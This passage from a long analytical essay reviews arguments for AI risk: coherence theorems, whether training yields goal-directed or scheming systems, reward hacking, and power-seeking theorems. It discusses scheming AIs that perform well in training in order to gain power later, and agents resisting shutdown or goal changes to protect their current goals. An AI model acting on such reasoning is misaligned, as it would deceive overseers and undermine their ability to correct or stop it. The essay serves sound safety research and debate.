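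Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what is coming and can plan for it. Suppose the agent has passed up A and now faces C and B, which is worse than A. The rule forbids B, so the agent must choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

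Yudkowsky, in a passage that Thornley quotes, suggests that people who doubt the importance of expected utility take an agent whose choices supposedly violate it and work out how to pump money from that agent. An agent that follows Thornley's rule has incomplete preferences but cannot be money-pumped, so avoiding sure losses does not imply maximising expected utility.

### Would an agent gain by completing its preferences?

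In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences are unstable. Wentworth had earlier written that such preferences weren't necessarily a problem, but Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build systems that don't resist shutdown.

Their example is a pair of friends who must share one pizza. Now and then someone offers them a different pizza, and they accept only if both prefer it. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

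| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The pair jointly prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either one, the same structure as the egg and the album. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell have them sign a contract before the offers begin. Under it, each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that the overall chance of ending with anchovy stays the same.

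Suppose that without the contract they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. The contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, giving 20%, 30% and 50%. John's expected utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell claim that any system with preferences of this kind has a similar improvement available, and that only a utility maximiser has none. A system that could modify itself, or a training process shaping a system, would therefore tend to complete the system's preferences.

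They present this as an intuitive sketch and list weak points. Oddly, the friends think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and the contract may fail if they disagree about which offers are likely. The argument also has an awkward implication for economics. If it is right, and if no single utility function describes a real market, as most economists hold, then someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

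The veto is a more serious problem, because the pair gets stuck only by refusing every trade that it does not positively prefer. An agent using Thornley's rule could plan to accept anchovy for mushroom and then pepperoni for anchovy, and it would reach the better pizza without a contract. So the example shows only that one way of choosing with incomplete preferences is wasteful. Wentworth and Lorell can still reply that an agent that always picks a plan no other plan beats may be hard to distinguish, in any one situation, from an agent with complete preferences. Completeness may then matter less than the dispute suggests for predicting what a system will do next. It matters more for Thornley's shutdown proposal, which depends on the agent's preferences staying incomplete.

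### Any behaviour maximises something

A different objection applies even if every capable system maximises expected utility. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the exact course of events the system brings about and 0 to every other. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect maximiser. Even the agent with the fruit is consistent if it prefers a cherry at one o'clock, a banana at two and an apple at three, each by more than a penny.

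Defenders of the argument therefore have to limit what the utility function can be about. Without a limit, every possible system satisfies the conclusion, so no prediction follows. If the function must concern something specific, such as money or the state of the world next year, the conclusion does rule out some systems. But the theorems give no reason to think that AI systems will care about those things, so defenders need a separate one. Shah's objection undercuts the step from maximising a utility function to having goals in any ordinary sense.

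*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that coherence can rule out some behavior if we limit what a system's values can depend on. Wentworth considers a fully predictable world and a system whose values depend only on the world's state at a final time. Suppose the system ends in state X when it could have reached Y, and from a different starting point ends in Y when it could have reached X. No assignment of values to final states fits both choices unless X and Y have equal value. The theorem assumes the limit on values rather than deriving it.

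Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. One candidate is simplicity, on which view a system is goal-directed if a simple utility function explains what it does. "Win the game" is short and predicts many moves, whereas a utility function that rewards one exact sequence of twitches is as long as a record of the twitches and so doesn't help predict the next one. This test is sensible, but researchers would have to apply it to actual systems, and the four axioms don't imply that capable systems will pass it.

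A third reply is that coherence pushes systems towards goals over time, even though it permits any behaviour. Grace (2021) makes this argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason, by its own standards, to make them more consistent, and an agent that does this repeatedly seems more likely to end up pursuing outcomes than twitching. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise treats a link between growing coherence and goal-directedness as plausible, but not logically necessary. This claim is more defensible than the original argument, but it describes a tendency, and its importance depends on how strong that tendency is.

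### Will capable systems avoid exploitation?

Bales and colleagues name two philosophers who have criticized the coherence argument, Thornley and Bales himself. Bales also disputes the argument's second premise, that advanced systems will not follow dominated strategies.

He points out that some successful organisations are exploitable in principle. Company boards often decide by majority vote, and majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards have kept majority voting despite fierce competition between companies, presumably because nobody exploits them this way in practice or because voting has other advantages.

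A money pump can harm a system only if someone operates it, and that person has to know the system's preferences and have the right things to trade. They would often have easier ways to exploit the system. Fraudsters use false information, investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with, and states threaten each other with force. Satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent against any of these. It also takes effort that developers could spend on teaching the system something more useful, such as how financial markets work.

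Adam Bales also finds a gap in the case for continuity. The best available argument shows that an agent that violates the axiom may pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest chance of some terrible outcome, which may be strange but isn't a certain loss. He disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money pump succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI system will behave.

Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that training will remove exploitable behaviour, because developers try to make systems competent and abandon the ones that waste resources. Adam Bales accepts a moderate version of this reply. He thinks such pressure will probably make systems more like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that they meet often or where exploitation is a real danger. But training corrects only the losses that occur in training, and it can correct them in more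 than one way. A system that kept losing dollars over eggs and albums might learn to rank the two, or it might learn Thornley's rule. Either would stop the losses, and the coherence argument gives no reason to expect the ranking.

### From consistency to danger

Grace agrees that full utility maximisation would make many goals dangerous. For example, a maximiser that wants everything to be red and one that wants everything to be a cube will compete for energy if it is scarce, even though everything could be a red cube. Even if AI systems do become more consistent, those that only tend to bring about some outcome, without taking every opportunity to do so, need not behave like this.

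Grace doubts whether a system that repairs its own inconsistencies will end up as a maximiser. She imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, yet now treats bananas, oranges and pears as equals. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successes but says she doesn't know.

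Even successful repairs take time. How quickly a particular system becomes more consistent and how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster are empirical questions. Without answers to them, we can't infer from the pressure toward consistency that a dangerous system will emerge within any given period. Consistency also doesn't require a system to look far ahead. A system that cared only about finishing its current task could satisfy all four axioms without having any long-range goal.

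These objections are all undercutting defeaters of the conclusion that capable AI will have goals, because they weaken the argument for it without giving evidence that it is false. Thornley rebuts the premise that the required theorems exist, but an argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. The closest thing to a rebuttal of the conclusion is a computational objection. Grace notes that no physical system can be an exact utility maximiser, because finding the best action across every detailed state of the world is intractable. This refutes only the strictest version of the conclusion. People are not exact maximisers either, and Grace thinks they are already close enough to be alarming.

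Yudkowsky has treated the theorems as central to understanding advanced AI, so these objections matter a great deal to his case but hardly affect Carlsmith's. In his exchange with Thornley, Shah says that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone. Anyone who expects goal-directed AI has to give other reasons, and he thinks there are plausible ones.

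## Whether training and demand produce goal-directed systems

If the coherence argument doesn't show that capable AI will have goals, the reasons to expect goals must come from how companies train AI systems and what customers want from them. Training could favour systems that pursue outcomes, because pursuing an outcome is often a good way to score well. Demand could too, because many people would rather pay for a system that does a job than for one that advises them on it. Unlike the coherence theorems, these are claims about causes, so observations of real systems can count against them.

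### What training rewards

Companies first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a stage called pre-training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) improves the predictions by gradually adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The predictions don't change the text that comes next, so trying to steer events wouldn't make them more accurate. People with goals wrote much of the text, and the model may need to represent those goals to predict it well. But representing a goal doesn't require having it, just as someone can predict a chess player's next move without caring who wins.

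Reinforcement learning on long tasks might produce goal pursuit even if nobody designed it. Suppose a model has to repair a large program and is rewarded only if the program passes a set of tests at the end. It must decide which files to read, try a repair, notice that the repair failed and try something else. A fixed set of responses would probably fail at the first surprise. A process that chooses steps for reaching the result would succeed more often, and SGD strengthens whatever led to success. Bales and colleagues list this unplanned emergence as one possibility, alongside developers building in goal pursuit on purpose.

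If training gives a system a goal, how far ahead that goal reaches depends partly on the length of the episode, the period over which training pushes the system to do well. If the reward depends only on what happens within an hour, training doesn't directly push the system to pursue outcomes a year away. A long-range goal would have to arise as a by-product or because developers deliberately trained for it. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith expects developers to have incentives to train systems over long periods, and suggests shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

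### Does a system trained on reward want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained to earn reward need not come to want reward. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. For example, when someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward strengthens a desire for reward itself mainly if the person was already thinking about reward.

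He applies the same reasoning to a system whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the system's habits of recognising trash and putting it away. The system may later work out that the button causes these changes, but this gives it no reason to seize the button, because doing so would turn it into a system that presses buttons instead of putting trash away.

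Turner argues that training can select for systems that earn a lot of reward without producing systems that mainly seek it. He compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly want to spread their genes. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training equally favours seeking reward, the object or red things. Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and he expects trained systems to have at most a weaker, secondary interest in it.

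He was writing about a particular family of training methods and said he had not analysed systems that begin as pre-trained language models, as most leading systems now do. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, scores and tests before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that leads to good performance without unnecessary reasoning. Models do learn to score highly in ways their developers did not intend. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, attributes this to training on imperfect measures, such as whether code passes its tests. But a model that cheats on a test may be pursuing reward or may only be trying to pass the test.

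Turner's argument undercuts the inference that a system trained on reward will want reward. It does little to weaken the broader claim that training produces goal-directed systems, because the trash collector in his example acts to get the trash put away.

### The counting argument

If reward doesn't determine a system's goals, systems with different goals could perform equally well. Carlsmith considers a system that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode.

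| Kind of system | What it values | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the intended goal | Gold coins in this episode | It wants them |
| Has a closely related goal | Something that nearly always comes with coins | Pursuing that thing also brings in coins |
| Seeks reward | Reward in this episode | Coins earn reward |
| Schemes | Almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips or staples | Doing well now helps it gain power later |

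A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AI systems. It must understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the training episode, and performing well must be a good way for it to gain power.

The counting argument starts from the variety of goals in the last row. The other kinds of system need fairly specific goals to do well, but a schemer could have almost any long-range goal, because nearly all of them would give it the same reason to behave. So among the systems that earn high reward, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. The conclusion is that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

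Carlsmith doubts this version of the argument because outcomes that are more numerous aren't necessarily more likely. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but people still build cars. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still go to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. A large ratio may also be easy to overcome. Suppose there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of SGD could halve the number of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would offset the ratio, and that is a small number of steps in a very large training run.

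He gives more weight to the "hazy" counting argument, which says that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them all. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. He estimates a 25% chance of scheming if developers use ordinary methods to train a somewhat better-than-human system on varied, long tasks. But he assumes that the system is already goal-directed and aware of its situation. Because the estimate and the counting argument both concern which goals a system would have if it had any, neither can support step 1 of the risk argument.

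### What counting leaves out

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn, because they would fit their training examples but fail on new ones. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also get most of the rest right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Counting functions would lead us to expect networks to fail on new problems, but they do learn to solve them.

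Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks often had parameters close to those of the networks that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) normally finds, which also do well on new examples. SGD must favour some solutions over others, so we can predict little about which kind it will find from how many of each exist.

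Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random line is drawn across the circle from edge to edge. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. Which answer is correct depends on how the line is chosen. Similarly, one cannot get a probability from "most goals are dangerous"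 without specifying how training arrives at a goal.

One reply to the comparison with overfitting is that we should count parameter settings instead of functions. SGD changes parameters, and a simple function can correspond to many more settings than a complicated one, so counting settings can predict that networks will learn to add. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay goes further and argues that counting and favouring simplicity are equivalent. A critic in the same discussion asks what counting adds if simplicity determines the probabilities.

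The critic also describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The system learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Many strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the system learned the intended one. Defenders answer that this system was far too simple to scheme. They say that if a system understands training, every long-range goal fits the examples, because giving the right answers serves them all. Scheming also differs from overfitting because a schemer could pursue the same goal in training and afterwards, so evidence that SGD avoids memorising its examples isn't yet evidence that it avoids schemers.

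The objection defeats the strict counting argument, but it does not show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Narrowing that gap requires knowing what SGD favours. Belrose and Pope point to evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Carlsmith notes that schemers have to do extra reasoning, which may lower their scores, and that before a system understands it is in training, SGD will penalise any long-range goal that leads it to give up reward. These considerations do not rely on counting, and experiments could test them.

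Belrose and Pope also question whether AI systems have goals that can be counted. The counting argument is most natural if a system stores its goal separately, so that someone could replace paperclips with staples without changing anything else. They think a trained network is more likely to have many context-dependent habits, which may or may not be useful to summarise as a goal. This would make scheming less likely, but it is compatible with step 1, which doesn't require a separately stored goal.

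### Language models as characters

Another view is that a language model plays a character, and that any goals belong to the character. In the 2025 essay *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that developers had left the character of the AI assistant largely unspecified, so the model had to work out what such a character would be like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a more systematic version of this view. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper compares the underlying model to an actor or author, and cites human-like behaviour that developers did not explicitly train, such as assistants that appear frustrated when they struggle with a task.

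This weakens the counting argument further. If the model draws on characters from human writing, its goals do not come from the full range of possible goals, and very few of those characters want to fill the universe with staples. But characters can have goals, and some fictional AI systems want power. Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI to the training data, which makes sense only if the examples affect what the Assistant becomes. A character that manages a project for several days must plan, so this account offers little reason to doubt that capable systems will be goal-directed in that limited sense.

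The account would fail if the underlying network had its own aims and pursued them through the character. It would also become less useful if long reinforcement learning turned the Assistant into something unlike any character in the pre-training text. The more of a system's training consists of long tasks with rewards, the less safely we can assume that pre-training still determines its goals.

### Telling the explanations apart

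Good behaviour in training does not show which of these accounts is correct. Redwood Research points out that a system that seeks reward, one with a mixture of context-dependent habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all do well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that these systems might act very differently afterwards. Reflection might also change a system's motives after training. *From personas to intentions* proposes that researchers also examine the model's internal workings and test it in situations where the possible motives would lead to different actions.

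Researchers could test the claim that training selects for goal pursuit by taking systems trained on long tasks and changing the tasks so that the systems' old habits no longer produce the result. If the systems kept repeating those habits, even as training tasks became longer, the claim would probably be false. If a model trained only to predict text did equally well on long tasks, that would undercut the evidence for the claim, because success on such tasks would no longer be a sign that reinforcement learning had selected for goals.

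Long-range goals need a separate test, because a system might adapt skilfully within a task and stop pursuing the result once the task ended. If many models, including ones that could recognise a test, stopped in this way, that would suggest that training produces planning but not long-range goals. Without agreed tests, each side can fit almost any behaviour to its own account. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that they offer no theory of AI preferences that data could refute.

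### Why customers might want agents

Even if training did not favour goal pursuit, developers might build it in because customers want it. Grace explains that a system without goals can do much of the thinking for a project, but a person still has to look at the objective, decide what needs doing and ask for each piece. A goal-directed system does that work too.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by Gwern Branwen, is the best-known argument that competition would push developers from tools to agents. A tool, in his sense, gives information or advice and leaves the decision to a person. Keeping that person involved makes the process slower and more expensive, so a competitor who removes them has an advantage. Gwern also argued that agency makes a system more capable, because it can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. If he is right,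 a company that refused to build agents would lose customers and fall behind technically.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an alternative, comprehensive AI services, in which advanced AI is a large collection of services that each do a limited task, such as designing a component or checking a proof. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection could come to cover any task people wanted done. Some services might act as agents, but no single system would need a goal that covered all the services. People could have one system propose plans and others criticise them, then decide for themselves which to carry out.

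Gwern and Drexler disagree less than they seem to. A system that books a trip or repairs a program acts without a person approving each step, as Gwern expected, but its task is still limited, as Drexler wanted. They mainly disagree about whether competition will keep removing those limits. Gwern's argument suggests that it will, because stopping to wait for a person slows the system down. Drexler can answer that limits on a task also make the result easier to check and the system easier to replace.

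*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes further than Drexler by proposing a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and take no actions in the world. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use the theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system could help with research. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that developers could block the action if that probability exceeded some threshold.

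A Scientist AI that matched the best agents would rebut Gwern's claim that agency makes systems more capable, but people could still build an agent out of it. A user could ask which action would most probably achieve some aim, take that action and ask again, and a short program could automate this process. The proposal's safety therefore depends on who controls the system as well as on how it works.

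### What companies built and bought

By late 2026, developers had built systems that could handle long tasks, and large companies were buying them. METR measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

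These figures count against one of Grace's 2022 scenarios, in which customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output without pursuing any goal. They also establish a narrow version of step 1, which is that developers can build, and customers want, systems that plan and carry out work that would take a person many hours.

The figures are much weaker evidence about long-range goals, because even a 16-hour task ends. Grace also argues that demand might stop at moderate goal-directedness, because a system that pursues its objective too single-mindedly will do things its owner did not expect. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in surprising ways. But she notes that some of the harm from unexpected actions would fall on people other than the buyer, so customers may still buy more agency than is good for society.

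Several observations would weaken the argument that demand will produce goal-directed systems. If companies gave up agents because their mistakes cost more than they saved, and went back to systems that advise people, that would be a rebutting defeater for the claim that demand favours agents. If non-agentic systems did the same work as well and as cheaply, that would remove the reason to expect competition to push developers towards agents. If demand remained strong but only for agents with narrow tasks, fixed time limits and no memory between sessions, it would explain why systems plan but not why they would have long-range goals.

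The opposite observation would be customers leaving agents to run for months with memory that persists between sessions and standing instructions, such as to increase a company's profits. Developers would then have a reason to train on much longer episodes, which Carlsmith considers riskier. The agents would also have long-term goals assigned by their customers, whether or not training produces hidden ones.

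## Whether most goals lead to seeking power

According to step 3 of the risk argument, an AI agent left running for months to increase a company's profits would have reason to seek power. Defenders of instrumental convergence expect most other goals to give an agent the same reason, so the danger would depend little on what the developers asked for.

Omohundro's drives are predictions about behaviour, whereas Bostrom began with the usefulness of certain means. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that these means would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as forms of power. Tarsney explains in *Will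 artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that an agent that survives, learns more or acquires resources is better able to achieve its goals.

Bostrom's inference runs together claims that need separate support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Agents with a wide range of goals would probably seek it.
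3. They would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

Usefulness alone doesn't make something worth pursuing. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad says he could use more money too, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

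Even an agent that seeks power may stop far short of causing a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation states, which can seek power without obliterating all their competitors because they may also care a little about the people in other states. To show that humans will lose control, one has to argue that some agents would be willing to disempower humanity to get what they want.

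### Two doors

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking. It was published at a machine-learning conference in 2021. In a simple case of the argument, an agent has to choose between two doors and can't come back. The first door leads to outcome A, and the second lets the agent pick one of outcomes B, C and D. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Three of the four are behind the second door, so that door is best with probability 3/4.

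Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average, across the goals it might have. In Thorstad's presentation, the formula is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's position, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from there onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. If the utilities in the small case are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent stays in whichever outcome it picks, the position behind the first door has a power of 1/2 and the position behind the second has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three draws.

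The general theorem counts rearrangements of utilities, so it doesn't require independent draws. Any four different utilities can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest utility behind the second door. Turner and colleagues prove that when one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They apply this to shutdown, which such models often represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. Staying on leads to more states, so most rearrangements favour it. They also conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

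The figure of 3/4 depends on our ignorance of the agent's goals. Suppose there is an even chance that training made A the agent's favourite, and that otherwise the utilities are as random as before. The probability that the second door is best is now

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8,

so the agent will more often choose the first door. Adding outcomes behind the second door can't fully reverse this. With a thousand of them, the probability would still be just under 1/2, because half the time the agent wants A. If A stands for letting people switch the agent off, the important question is how reliably training produces agents that prefer it, and the number of alternatives can't tell us that.

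### Systems that don't optimise

The 2021 theorem concerns optimal behaviour, but real systems make mistakes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to behaviour that falls short of the optimum by no more than a fixed amount. In the same year, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published a broader result about "retargetable" decision-makers, whose choices can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward function used in training.

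A retargetable system doesn't have to maximise anything. For example, a system might go through the door to its favourite outcome 60% of the time and otherwise toss a coin to choose a door. It would then take the second door with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. The coin tosses weaken the tendency but don't remove it, because the other choices still depend on the system's goal.

Turner has cautioned against reading too much into some of his own results. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he softened an earlier claim because one of the relationships he had shown was "a bit tautological", with both sides depending on the same variable. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a counterexample to the link between power and optimal behaviour, in which a move to a position with a power of 3/4 is less likely to be the best one than a move to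 a position with a power of 2/3. Turner later argued that systems trained on reward need not want reward. This further limits the results, because a theorem about the best way to earn a reward doesn't establish what a system trained on that reward will do.

The theorems also describe a population of possible agents. In an online discussion, Jannes Elstner accepts that Turner's results show only that many agents in such a population will seek power, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent probably will. Elstner adds that Victoria Krakovna's later work extending the theorems bears more directly on particular trained agents.

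### Thorstad's objections

In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that these results don't support the conclusion about human disempowerment. One reason is that "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense when it puts itself in a better position to save them. The theorems don't show that this would harm anyone.

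Another objection uses an imaginary Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If we add a third door to the small case, leading to twelve ways of counting sheep, and count outcomes as before, the third door is best with probability 12/16, or 3/4. By this reasoning, developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that the twelve outcomes are nearly the same, we should not have drawn the utilities of those outcomes independently. But then, Thorstad argues, we can't conclude much from a model's representing shutdown as one state, because we could replace that state with a large network without changing the agent's behaviour much.

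Defenders can reply that grouping similar outcomes together helps their case. For an agent that cares about the outside world, being switched off and counting sheep are much the same, because either way it no longer affects that world, while an active agent can still choose among many different futures. This is a good reply for such agents, but it depends on knowing which differences an agent cares about, so it no longer applies to every possible goal.

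Thorstad also objects to treating an agent's values as if they could easily have been rearranged. A decent person who meets an old lady at a crossing is unlikely to rob, blackmail or murder her, even though most rearrangements of that person's values would favour one of these crimes over helping her. Thorstad expects a capable AI system to learn enough about morality to be unlikely to commit such crimes too. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

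This is evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but not good evidence of how it would act in a long task with real opportunities. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. His comparison with the old lady undercuts the inference from the theorems, much as similar objections undercut the counting argument for scheming, but it doesn't show that training will produce decent agents.

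A little concern for people may not be enough either. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. If changes to the human region could lose it at most 10 units by its own standards, and stripping that region would let it gain 12 elsewhere, it will not leave the region alone. Thorstad replies that the designers could give the human region a large weight. They could do that in the model, but whether developers can do the same with a trained system is the alignment problem again.

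### Random desires

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would choose. In a one-off decision between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

This is consistent with the figure of 3/4. The agent at the doors has four complete plans, one for each outcome. In any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. Each of the four is best overall with probability 1/4, and three of them begin with the second door, so the best plan begins there with probability 3/4. Gallow agrees that random desires bias Sia towards acts that give her more choices later. He also finds a bias towards keeping her present desires, which supports one item on Bostrom's list, and a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive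 enhancement, new technology or resources.

Sia is biased against chance because an uncertain act mixes outcomes she likes with ones she dislikes, so its expected utility tends to be middling. An act with a single certain outcome is more often either her best option or her worst. This bias can conflict with her bias towards having more choices, because an act that leaves many choices open also makes the future harder to predict. In an online exchange about a draft of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

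Gallow's results weaken the case for Bostrom's list if AI desires are random, but those desires probably aren't random. He assumes that learning how much Sia likes one possible world tells us nothing about how much she likes another. But an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips presumably also likes one with a million and one. Bales and colleagues criticize both sides of the dispute more broadly. They argue that what matters is the goals future systems will actually have, and that human intentions, training data and technical limits will constrain those goals. Gallow himself says that his probability distribution over desires is the assumption to challenge, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead.

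### Promoting a goal and keeping it

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and examines two kinds. On probabilistic views, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. On fit-based views, it does so by being a suitable match for the goal. Sharadin is sceptical of instrumental convergence arguments.

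In the probabilistic version, whether an action helps an agent reach its goal depends on what the action is compared with. Suppose an agent wants one particular stamp, and founding a company would raise its chance of getting the stamp from 0% to 60%, compared with doing nothing. If the agent could simply buy the stamp with a 95% chance of success, founding the company instead would lower its chance to 60%. The agent should then buy the stamp, even though founding a company is better than doing nothing. A list of means that are better than doing nothing therefore can't establish that agents will seek power.

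In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rational agents need not tend to protect their goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that has abandoned a goal doesn't violate this requirement by not pursuing it.

The problem for the timing argument is that an agent can foresee a change to its goal. If an agent that wants paperclips learns that its developers will give it a different goal tomorrow, it still wants paperclips today, and preventing the change may be the best way to get them. The argument therefore seems stronger against the idea that changing a goal is irrational in itself than against the idea that an agent may have reason to prevent a change beforehand. Even if it succeeds completely, it leaves the case for seeking survival and resources largely intact, because an agent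 can use both for its current goal.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although the coherence theorems don't show that capable systems must do so. He assumes very little else about its goals: they don't favour any outcome in advance, no set of goals is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

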